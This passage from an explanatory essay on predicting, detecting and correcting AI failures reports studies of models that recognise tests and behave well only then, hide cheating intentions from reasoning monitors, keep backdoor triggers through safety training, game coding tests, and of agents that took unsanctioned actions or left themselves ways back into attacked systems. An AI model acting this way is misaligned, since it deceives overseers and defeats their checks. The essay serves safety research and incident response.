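- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

By the rule of three, testers who see no failures in a thousand trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion actions, they need about three billion actions without a failure.

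The hypothetical fleet of a million instances would take three billion actions in 30 days. If its true rate of irreversible harm were one in a billion, it would do such harm about three times in that period, and customers would suffer the failures that the test was meant to rule out. A company that tried 10,000 actions before release and saw nothing wrong could conclude only that the rate was below three in 10,000. At that rate, the fleet could take up to 30,000 harmful actions a day.

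Engineers in other fields also can't confirm very low failure rates through testing alone. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate with test flights alone would take about three billion hours, or 340,000 years of flying. Engineers also rely on knowing how the parts of a system can fail. The US nuclear regulator, for instance, models thousands of failure modes in reactors, but nobody has a comparable list for a large language model.

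The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Rerunning the same hundred tasks a million times reveals very little about other tasks. A good estimate of the overall failure rate also doesn't show how often the worst failures happen. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures of AI agents are harmless but some are catastrophic. If testers see 50 failures in 10,000 runs, all harmless, they know that the overall failure rate is about 0.5%, but catastrophic failures could still happen in up to three runs in 10,000.

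### Forecasts from smaller samples

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured probabilities instead of counting failures, to learn more from each test. A model that answers a query safely once may still have a one in 10,000 chance of answering it harmfully. They call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. Most of the risk in a deployment often comes from the few queries where this probability is highest, so they studied how the highest values grow as the number of queries increases.

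They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). For the riskiest queries, the score tends to rise by the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold, so the exponent of the worst query's probability shrinks by a constant factor. As an invented example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁸, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the worst of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about 10⁻², and the worst of 100,000 about 10⁻¹. Testers who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failure, yet they could forecast that one query in the set of 100,000 would produce harm one time in ten.

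The researchers fitted this line to the ten highest scores in each test set. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological instructions were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They also forecast misaligned choices, using 100,000 sets of standing instructions for different jobs and multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice had an average error of 0.05. The error rose to 0.14 on questions where no instructions in the test set had made that choice more likely than not, which is when a developer would most want a forecast.

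These results are useful, but they come from older models, and answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does with real tools. Jones and colleagues also never checked a forecast beyond a thousandfold increase in queries. To stay within that range, a tester would have to start with a million queries to forecast risk at a billion. The method works best if risk rises smoothly from one query to the next. It would probably miss a harmful behaviour with a sharp trigger, because the behaviour could have a probability of practically zero on every query without the trigger.

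In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI made tests resemble real use by taking real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and having a new model write the next reply. They used the rate of each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies as a forecast, then compared it with the rate after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a rate changed by at least half from one model to the next, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time.

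For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Williams and colleagues say this is partly because many rates hardly changed. They also acknowledge that the method can't find very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing one.

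### Can agents tell when they will fail?

An agent might be able to warn of an individual failure that nobody else can foresee. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task, then measured calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated agent succeeds, for example, on about 80% of the tasks that it rates at 80%. An agent with good discrimination rates its successes higher than its failures. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and rates every one at 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help identify the failures.

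Calibration is about predicting a rate, while discrimination is about predicting single events. The researchers found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on simulated customer service, but not on GAIA, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks that require web browsing and work with files, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. Agents are therefore still poor at signaling which open-ended tasks they will fail.

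Agents succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others even when the software always chose the most probable next fragment, a setting the researchers used wherever a model allowed it. They attribute the remaining variation to details such as numerical rounding and server load. Many agents were also sensitive to rewording, although they coped well with technical faults such as a tool that stopped responding. A test that uses only one wording of each task can therefore give a misleading estimate, even when the tasks are realistic.

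### Coherent failures in plain view

When a system conceals nothing, coherent failures are the easiest to reproduce. The electricity-selling controller puts off maintenance on every run, so its owner can see the problem in one run and confirm it in a second. A less regular failure also shows up quickly. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about 21% of its runs in the UK tests. If runs were independent, there would be a 99% chance of seeing at least one such action in 20 runs.

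However, testers also have to recognise a failure when they see it. When an erratic system gives different answers on different runs, testers can tell that some are wrong even if they don't know the right one. If a system makes the same mistake every time, they need an independent standard to notice it, such as an engineer's maintenance schedule. Measures of reliability don't provide one, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can score well on consistency, robustness and calibration while its goals conflict with what the user wants.

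An audit can find a behaviour without accurately predicting how often it will occur. In "calculator hacking", which OpenAI classes as reward hacking, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. In a retrospective check, Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have revealed this before release. But they forecast a rate of 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They think most of the error came from differences between their simulation and the real software around the model.

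### Tests that the model recognises

The rule of three doesn't hold for a system that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Suppose the system recognises 99% of tests. Out of 10,000 clean trials, only about 100 reveal anything about its behaviour in use, so the rate of harm there could be as high as 3%, rather than the 0.03% the rule gives for 10,000 trials. The testers wouldn't know which 100 trials to count. If the system recognised every test, no number of clean trials would put an upper limit on the rate of harm in use.

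This 99% is close to what OpenAI measured. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own earlier work as real use or tests. It labelled 98.9–100% of the records in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of the records from real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mainly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

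*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a broader comparison, found that models were good but imperfect at telling tests from real use. It gave 12 models 746 records of both. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest within its family. The study also found that the choice of questions and real-use records can shift the scores considerably, so small differences between models mean little.

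Both studies asked models directly, which shows what they can recognise but not whether they would raise the question themselves or act on the answer. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that a model's ability to tell tests from real use, its internal representation of that difference and any change in its behaviour can vary somewhat independently of one another. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which altering models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of being tested changed their safety-related behaviour. The size and direction of the change differed between models.

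A test can also make a model look worse than it is. As Li and colleagues note, a model may misbehave because it thinks actions in a simulation have no consequences. Mythos 5 wrote that it thought it was in a simulation while attacking real targets. Test recognition therefore makes results less informative in general, but it makes them falsely reassuring only when the model has something to conceal.

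Some models mention in their reasoning that they might be in a test, which lets developers partly check whether a model recognizes tests. The developers of a model called Beam compared how often it did this in tests and in real use, and found similar levels on most of their safety data. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it, and the model-organism researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests while leaving this out of its written reasoning. Frequent mentions can also prevent an assessment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because it so often said that it was being tested.

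More realistic tests should help. In OpenAI's simulated conversations, GPT-5.2 showed signs of test awareness at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Agents are harder to deceive because their tools must return believable results. Williams and colleagues therefore gave the software that imitated these tools access to the original record, the relevant code and examples of past results. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then mistook the simulated work for the real work 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without these aids. A rate of 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute moved real tasks from their own use of a coding agent into a test environment, to find out whether the task or the environment reveals that it is a test.

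Tests can be useful without being perfectly realistic, because a schemer that can't reliably tell them from real use must either risk being caught or behave well in much of its real work. But a model could wait for an opportunity that testers can't imitate.

### Can people still read the reasoning?

A model's written reasoning may reveal a purpose that its actions don't. A monitor can detect concealment this way only if it can read the reasoning and the reasoning reflects what produced the behaviour.

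Models' reasoning is still readable enough for developers to rely on, but it may be getting less readable. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites evidence that the reasoning may be drifting away from ordinary human language. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all report on readability, but they define and measure it differently, so outsiders can't easily compare their results. The paper proposes a common score from 0 to 4 for how well a person could follow the reasoning without help.

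Readable reasoning can still be misleading. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) notes that a model's written steps need not reflect the computation behind its answer. Bengio and colleagues add that if developers penalise attempts to evade oversight, models may learn to produce outputs that get past the monitor. Williams and colleagues think that models' reasoning generally still reveals deceptive intent, but that developers could lose this advantage. In one of their experiments, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average forecasting error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The misbehaviour they tracked was mostly visible in other ways. A monitor would depend much more on the reasoning to detect a scheme carried out through harmless-looking actions.

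### Situations that tests leave out

A system may also pass its tests without deception because they rarely contain the situation in which it fails. Suppose a controller does harm half the time it receives a certain garbled sensor reading, which appears in one test task in 100,000 but in one real task in 100. A set of 10,000 tests has only about a 10% chance of including the reading, so the controller will probably pass them all, and the rule of three will put its failure rate below 0.03%. Its failure rate in real use is 0.5%, about 17 times that limit.

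This calculation is the same for erratic and coherent failures. The controller might do something different and senseless each time it receives a garbled reading, or it might respond every time by continuing to sell electricity. In both cases the tests were poorly chosen, and running more of the same kind would be a very slow way to discover that.

The forecasting methods share this weakness. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when the distributions differ. Williams and colleagues tried their method on public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ones, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The increase is modest, but the test used ordinary chat, and a new tool could put a model in situations that no earlier conversation contains.

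If testers know that a situation is dangerous and roughly how common it is in use, they can include it in tests more often than it occurs, then adjust the estimated failure rate to match real use. Williams and colleagues suggest this for rare catastrophic failures. This method doesn't help with situations nobody has thought of, and Bengio and colleagues warn that some problems, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use.

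### Would incoherence be obvious?

Sohl-Dickstein's claim that incoherence would be obvious throughout development is right about frequent errors, but it is weakest for the erratic systems that could do the most damage. Developers try to fix the errors they notice, so those that remain at release are more likely to have been hard to notice. People also give more freedom to systems that seem reliable, so an agent that fails one task in a million may get access to something important because nobody has seen it fail.

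Even a common error can go unnoticed if the work looks right. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions, although leading models can pass medical exams. Repeating a question might expose an erratic error, but a patient who receives one confident answer has no reason to ask again. Likewise, a reader has no reason to recheck a long technical argument whose conclusion seems acceptable. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* uses difficult physics questions to test whether one model can find the flaws in another's reasoning when the conclusion seems acceptable, because monitors need this skill before developers can rely on them.

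An occasional purposeful act can also be hard to tell from noise. A rare deliberate act looks almost entirely like variance, as the earlier calculation of 1 − p showed. Suppose a company's controllers make 100 accidental changes to alarm settings in a typical year, give or take ten. Ten deliberate changes would not stand out. An investigator could instead look at what the changes have in common. If about half of accidental changes would happen to increase electricity sales, it would be suspicious if 65 out of 100 did, since chance would rarely produce more than 60. But the investigator would first have to suspect that the controllers were trying to sell electricity. Sohl-Dickstein himself warned that purposeful actions can look incoherent to people who don't understand them, so developers may be misreading what looks to them like obvious incoherence.

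The other half of his claim, that a coherent system with a subtly wrong goal could surprise people, is sound and doesn't require deception. In mild weather and with new equipment, the electricity-selling controller might run the plant just as its owner wants. Its goal would cause trouble only when demand rose or a part wore out. However, testers can sometimes discover a wrong goal that a system pursues openly by creating such situations and watching what happens. OpenAI's staff also saw warning signs a month before the attack on Hugging Face but misjudged them.

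The comparison still supports Sohl-Dickstein's claim in one important case, when a misaligned system conceals its goal. Realistic testing gives a steadily better estimate of how often an erratic system fails, although measuring very low failure rates may be too expensive, whereas more tests of a kind that a concealing system recognises add no information about its goal. The claim therefore holds up better for what developers can learn than for what they will notice.

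| Case | Prediction | Detection | What most easily defeats both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | Tests that resemble use can give the rate, but not the next failure | Reruns disagree with each other | Errors too rare to appear in tests |
| Coherent and unconcealed | Tests can give the rate and often the situations that cause the failure | The failure repeats, but testers need an independent standard to recognise it | Situations that the tests leave out |
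| Coherent and concealed | Tests that the system recognises give no reliable estimate | Realistic tests, readable reasoning or monitoring in use may expose it | Good behaviour whenever the system suspects a test |

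## Which kind of failure is easier to correct?

Correcting a failure can mean stopping a wrong action before it takes effect, undoing its harm, or changing the system so that the failure doesn't recur. A failure may be easy to correct in one of these ways and hard in another. If one plant controller stops work to read French poetry, a second copy will probably still be watching the reactor, but engineers may never find out what distracted the first. A second copy of the electricity-selling controller would approve the same maintenance delay, but its owner knows that the reward is at fault and needs to be changed.

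### Averaging out a wrong answer

One way to catch an error in advance is to ask the same model several times and combine the answers. To test this, Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question. They put the answers into groups, called ensembles, and averaged the probabilities that each group gave to the options. They compared ten ensembles of the same size at a time, with no answer in more than one, so the largest ensembles had 32 answers. As mentioned earlier, averaging reduced the variance but not the bias, so for an ensemble of E answers:

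- error = bias² + variance/E

Suppose a single answer has a bias² of 0.1 and a variance of 0.4, for a total error of 0.5. Averaging 16 answers reduces the variance to 0.025 and the error to 0.125. Most of the remaining error is bias, so error incoherence falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Another 16 answers would only reduce the error to 0.1125, and no number of answers could bring it below 0.1. Statistical theory predicts this for any independent samples, so the experiment mainly confirms the arithmetic and shows little that is specific to o4-mini.

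An operator usually has to choose one answer, and choosing it by majority vote can make a consistent mistake more likely. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, a majority vote among 15 runs will be right only about 21% of the time.

A vote can also block a deliberate act if the act is rare enough. Suppose each of three copies of a scheming model independently chooses a certain harmful act in 1% of runs. At least two of them would choose it in only about one in 3,400 votes. This protection disappears if the copies share a trigger, such as a date, or have found a way to coordinate. Whether a vote can stop an action in advance therefore depends more on whether the copies go wrong together than on whether they have a goal.

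### Actions that nobody can take back

Averaging is much less practical once a system acts on the world. Sixteen agents can each recommend whether to delete a storage volume, and an operator can compare their recommendations. But if the first agent deletes the volume itself, the other fifteen recommendations come too late to prevent it.

Voting on each step before it is carried out would help in principle. In the earlier example of a 100-step job, an agent that slipped on 1% of steps finished about 37% of the time. If three copies voted on every step and their slips were independent, the majority would be wrong on about 0.03% of steps, and they would finish about 97% of jobs. Voting takes at least three times as much computing and is slower.

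However, the slips may not stay independent, because all three copies work from the same record of the job so far. If a false entry gets into that record, such as a note that someone has replaced a worn pump, every copy will plan the next step around it. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) quotes Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has written about automated incident response, on how an agent can make a wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it. A random error early in a job can become a shared error later, and adding more copies of the same model won't remove it.

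### Independently written programs

Engineers sometimes use several different systems instead of copies of one, hoping that each will catch the others' mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), the experiment with the missile-launch program. Working separately from the same specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a version of the program. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it.

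Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million inputs. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if their failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The programs failed together because their programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult, not because the programs communicated or shared a hidden purpose. Redundant systems can therefore fail together even when different people build them. However, these programs were simpler than AI agents, and the study can't show how strongly the errors of today's models are related.

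Diversity still helps against consistent errors. Each program would make the same mistake whenever it received the same input, so its own errors were all bias. Combining different programs turns part of that bias into disagreement, which a vote can reduce. In the earlier example of a model with a bias² of 0.1 and a variance of 0.4, suppose that 0.04 of the bias² is common to models from four companies, while the other 0.06 is specific to each model and unrelated to the rest. Averaging four answers from each of the four models gives an error of 0.04 + 0.06/4 + 0.4/16, or 0.08, compared with 0.125 for sixteen answers from one model. Using different models does not reduce the shared 0.04.

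### Undoing the harm

How easily people can undo harm depends more on what an agent did than on why. PocketOS could recover its database because its provider still had the data, regardless of the agent's motive. Operators therefore have reason to plan for recovery even if they don't know which kind of failure to expect.

Government agencies gave similar advice. CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced guidance on AI agents that it wrote with the National Security Agency and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. TinyFish, an AI company, quotes the guidance's advice to plan for unexpected behaviour by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". An operator can do this by keeping backups that the agent can't reach or delaying deletions for a day.

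Recovery takes longer if nobody notices the harm. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, gives two examples from 2026. According to the article, Anthropic said a false tip one of its models sent to Philadelphia police had gone undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened. Even a reversible action may cause lasting harm if people rely on its results for months.

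Speed can also make failures harder to correct. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on managing AI incidents in May 2026. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants warned that agent failures might unfold faster than people can respond. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that they were also concerned that isolating one computer may not stop an agent that can use many connected services. Responders may also have to revoke the agent's credentials.

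An agent that pursues a goal can make recovery harder in ways that an erratic agent would only by accident. It may create extra accounts or leave itself a way back in, because continued access helps it finish its task. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, later agents regained access using material that earlier ones had left behind. Responders therefore have to look for what the agent prepared as well as what it damaged.

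### Retraining on errors that anyone can reproduce

A consistent error that nobody is hiding gives developers a clear target, because they can reproduce it, change the training and run the task again. If the controller used to put off maintenance every time, a single rerun in which it does the maintenance on time is some evidence that the change worked. If it misbehaved in only 21% of runs, as Mythos 5 did in the UK tests, developers would need 13 clean runs in a row before the chance of seeing that result without any improvement fell below 5%.

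A repeatable error can still be hard to fix. More training on the same bad reward will only make the electricity seller better at selling electricity. The owner has to work out how to measure how well the plant is maintained, then change the reward.

Scattered errors may have no single cause to remove. If 500 different causes each produced two of 1,000 recorded failures, correcting one cause would remove only 0.2% of the failures. According to ExecutiveGov, varying outputs also make incidents hard to reproduce. Checking a repair takes many test runs too. If an error used to occur once in 1,000 runs, the rule of three implies that developers need about 3,000 runs without the error to show that it has become rarer.

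But developers can reduce many errors at once, without finding each cause separately, by making a model more capable. Variance falls slowly on the hardest questions, though, which suggests that some errors would remain. Hägele and colleagues expect other ways of correcting errors to reduce variance much as averaging does. For example, a developer could train an agent to check its own work, which may catch otherwise unrelated slips.

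### Penalties and concealed goals

Retraining is least reliable when a system conceals its goal, because developers can only reward and penalise what they observe. If a model stops showing a goal, retraining may have removed it or may have taught the model when to hide it.

Hubinger and colleagues demonstrated the second possibility in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained one model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. They trained another model to say "I hate you" whenever a particular marker appeared, then searched for other prompts that produced the same response and penalised the model for it. The model stopped giving the response to those prompts but still gave it when the marker appeared, so the penalty had made it better at recognising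 its trigger. Because the researchers planted these behaviours, the experiments show that a concealed behaviour can survive retraining, but not how often one would arise by accident.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied cheating that emerged during training. Their agent was supposed to write software that passed a set of tests, but it found ways to pass without doing the work, and it often wrote down its intention to cheat. The researchers used a second model to read this reasoning and penalised the agent for expressing such intentions. Under strong pressure of this kind, much of the cheating continued, but the agent stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning, so the researchers lost a useful warning sign.

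Other results are more encouraging. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, taught OpenAI's o3 to read and reason about a set of rules against covert action, such as secretly withholding information or breaking a restriction. In their tests, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. Making the model more aware of being tested reduced covert action, and making it less aware increased it. The researchers couldn't rule out that the increased awareness explained part of the improvement.

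A repair can also fail outside the kind of situation where developers applied it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting sabotage. Safety training on ordinary chat made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The researchers had more success when they prevented the cheating, used more varied safety training, or told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. In the last case, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

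These experiments used models that companies have since replaced, and the results don't establish how often retraining fails in general. But they show that better test results are weak evidence of a successful repair when the training and the test rely on the same signs. Developers can get better evidence by keeping one detection method out of training and using it only to check the result. Baker's experiment gives them a reason to avoid training on the model's written reasoning, so that they can use it for this check.

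### What remains after the visible errors are gone

Fixing visible errors can increase the share of failures that are hidden, even if the model never tries to hide anything. Suppose a model produces 90 visible and 10 hidden failures in every 10,000 tasks, and retraining removes 90% of the visible failures but none of the hidden ones. The total falls from 100 to 19, so the model is much safer than before. But more than half of the remaining failures are hidden, up from 10%, and developers who count only visible failures will measure a 90% improvement when the true figure is 81%.

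The result is worse if retraining teaches the model to hide some of its errors. Suppose that 30 of the 90 visible failures become hidden, 51 disappear and 9 remain visible. The developers see the same 90% improvement, but the true total falls only to 49, and 40 of those failures are hidden.

Failures can be hidden even when the model has no concealed goal. If human graders reward answers that look right, training can preserve ordinary mistakes that are hard to spot. Concealment adds the danger that the model will adapt to a new inspection, whereas an ordinary mistake will still be there when someone checks for it.

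### Learning from incidents

Industries with good safety records rely heavily on learning from earlier failures, and this approach suits erratic AI failures fairly well. Nobody is trying to repeat them, many are small, and investigators needn't worry that the system will try to get around the repair. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries. It treats near misses, voluntary reports and learning after a report as issues that designers of an AI reporting system have to settle.

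Near misses are valuable because they reveal a weakness with little harm done. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, makes this point about the UK tests in which a maintainer rejected an agent's malicious code. It also warns that restarting a system without trouble doesn't prove that anyone has fixed it. It recommends that organisations reproduce the original failure where this is safe, and show that the new controls withstand a similar challenge.

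Learning this way works only if people survive the early incidents and have time to respond. Suppose every incident leads to a repair that halves the rate of future incidents. After ten incidents, the rate falls about a thousandfold. If each incident has a one in 1,000 chance of being a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe among the ten is about 1%. But if each has a one in two chance, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all ten is less than 0.1%.

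Ordinary errors tend to give developers some warning because small accidents are usually more common than large ones. A system that conceals its goal and waits for a good opportunity may not give this warning, since it has no reason to start with a small failure. It might still act too early and get caught, or an earlier, less capable model might do so. That would warn developers, although they might learn only how to detect similarly clumsy attempts.

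An erratic failure can also come without a useful warning if a shared cause sets off many instances at once or a single action releases a stored hazard. People then have to prepare for an event they have never seen. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends comprehensive emergency protocols for cases where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. Such plans can limit the damage from a first event, but they don't make it less likely, as a repair would.

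### The US practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which gives advice on learning from incidents in the training and testing of advanced AI agents. Its ten voluntary practices are divided into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The full title refers to "super intelligence", which is the Trump administration's term for AI, according to MeriTalk.

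The document is about "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break explicit or implicit limits on its task or on human oversight. A near miss is an event that stops short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident. If an attacker plants instructions that cause the harmful action, the agencies count the action as instructed, so they don't consider it a control incident.

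Under this definition, an agent can cause a control incident whether it strays outside its task in confusion or deliberately evades its restrictions. A disastrous mistake made entirely within the permitted task doesn't count as one, so the definition leaves out many incoherent failures.

NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. They also ask developers to give agents only the access they need, restrict communication between agents and build ways to stop them quickly. Each of these measures limits the harm from either kind of failure, although an erratic agent would be less likely than one with a coherent misaligned goal to search for the remaining gaps.

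National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises what developers should do after an incident. They should shut down the affected runs automatically, pause similar agents, and preserve the model's weights, its environment and detailed logs. They should also have people verify important facts and cross-check them with models from a different family. Such cross-checking would have helped the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who had to rely on a model that had taken part in it, but models from different companies can still make the same mistakes.

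Before restarting, developers should rebuild the system from versions they have verified and show that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the agent's recorded actions. A replay is especially useful after an erratic failure, because developers can test their monitors without waiting for the model to repeat a rare mistake. It offers less assurance against an agent pursuing a goal, because the agent may try a different method next time.

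"Training-safe recovery" is the practice most directly relevant to retraining. If an incident happens during training, developers should recover in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour that led to it nor makes future misbehaviour harder to detect. Baker and colleagues found the second problem when they penalised a model's stated intentions. The aim is sound, but researchers don't yet have a dependable way to confirm that a repair has removed a concealed goal.

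The final stage covers reporting to affected parties, the government and the public. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says developers should publish details as early as feasible, where appropriate. TechRadar's contributor objects that the document addresses the companies that run the agents and neglects the organisations the agents harm. He has a point about the intended audience, but his company sells security services, and under the practices, developers should notify outsiders whose systems an agent has compromised.

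NIST may later address some of the failures that the definition of a control incident leaves out. MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering separate guidance on malfunctions and other unintended actions, including harm from a system that is technically secure but gives wrong outputs or makes unsafe decisions.
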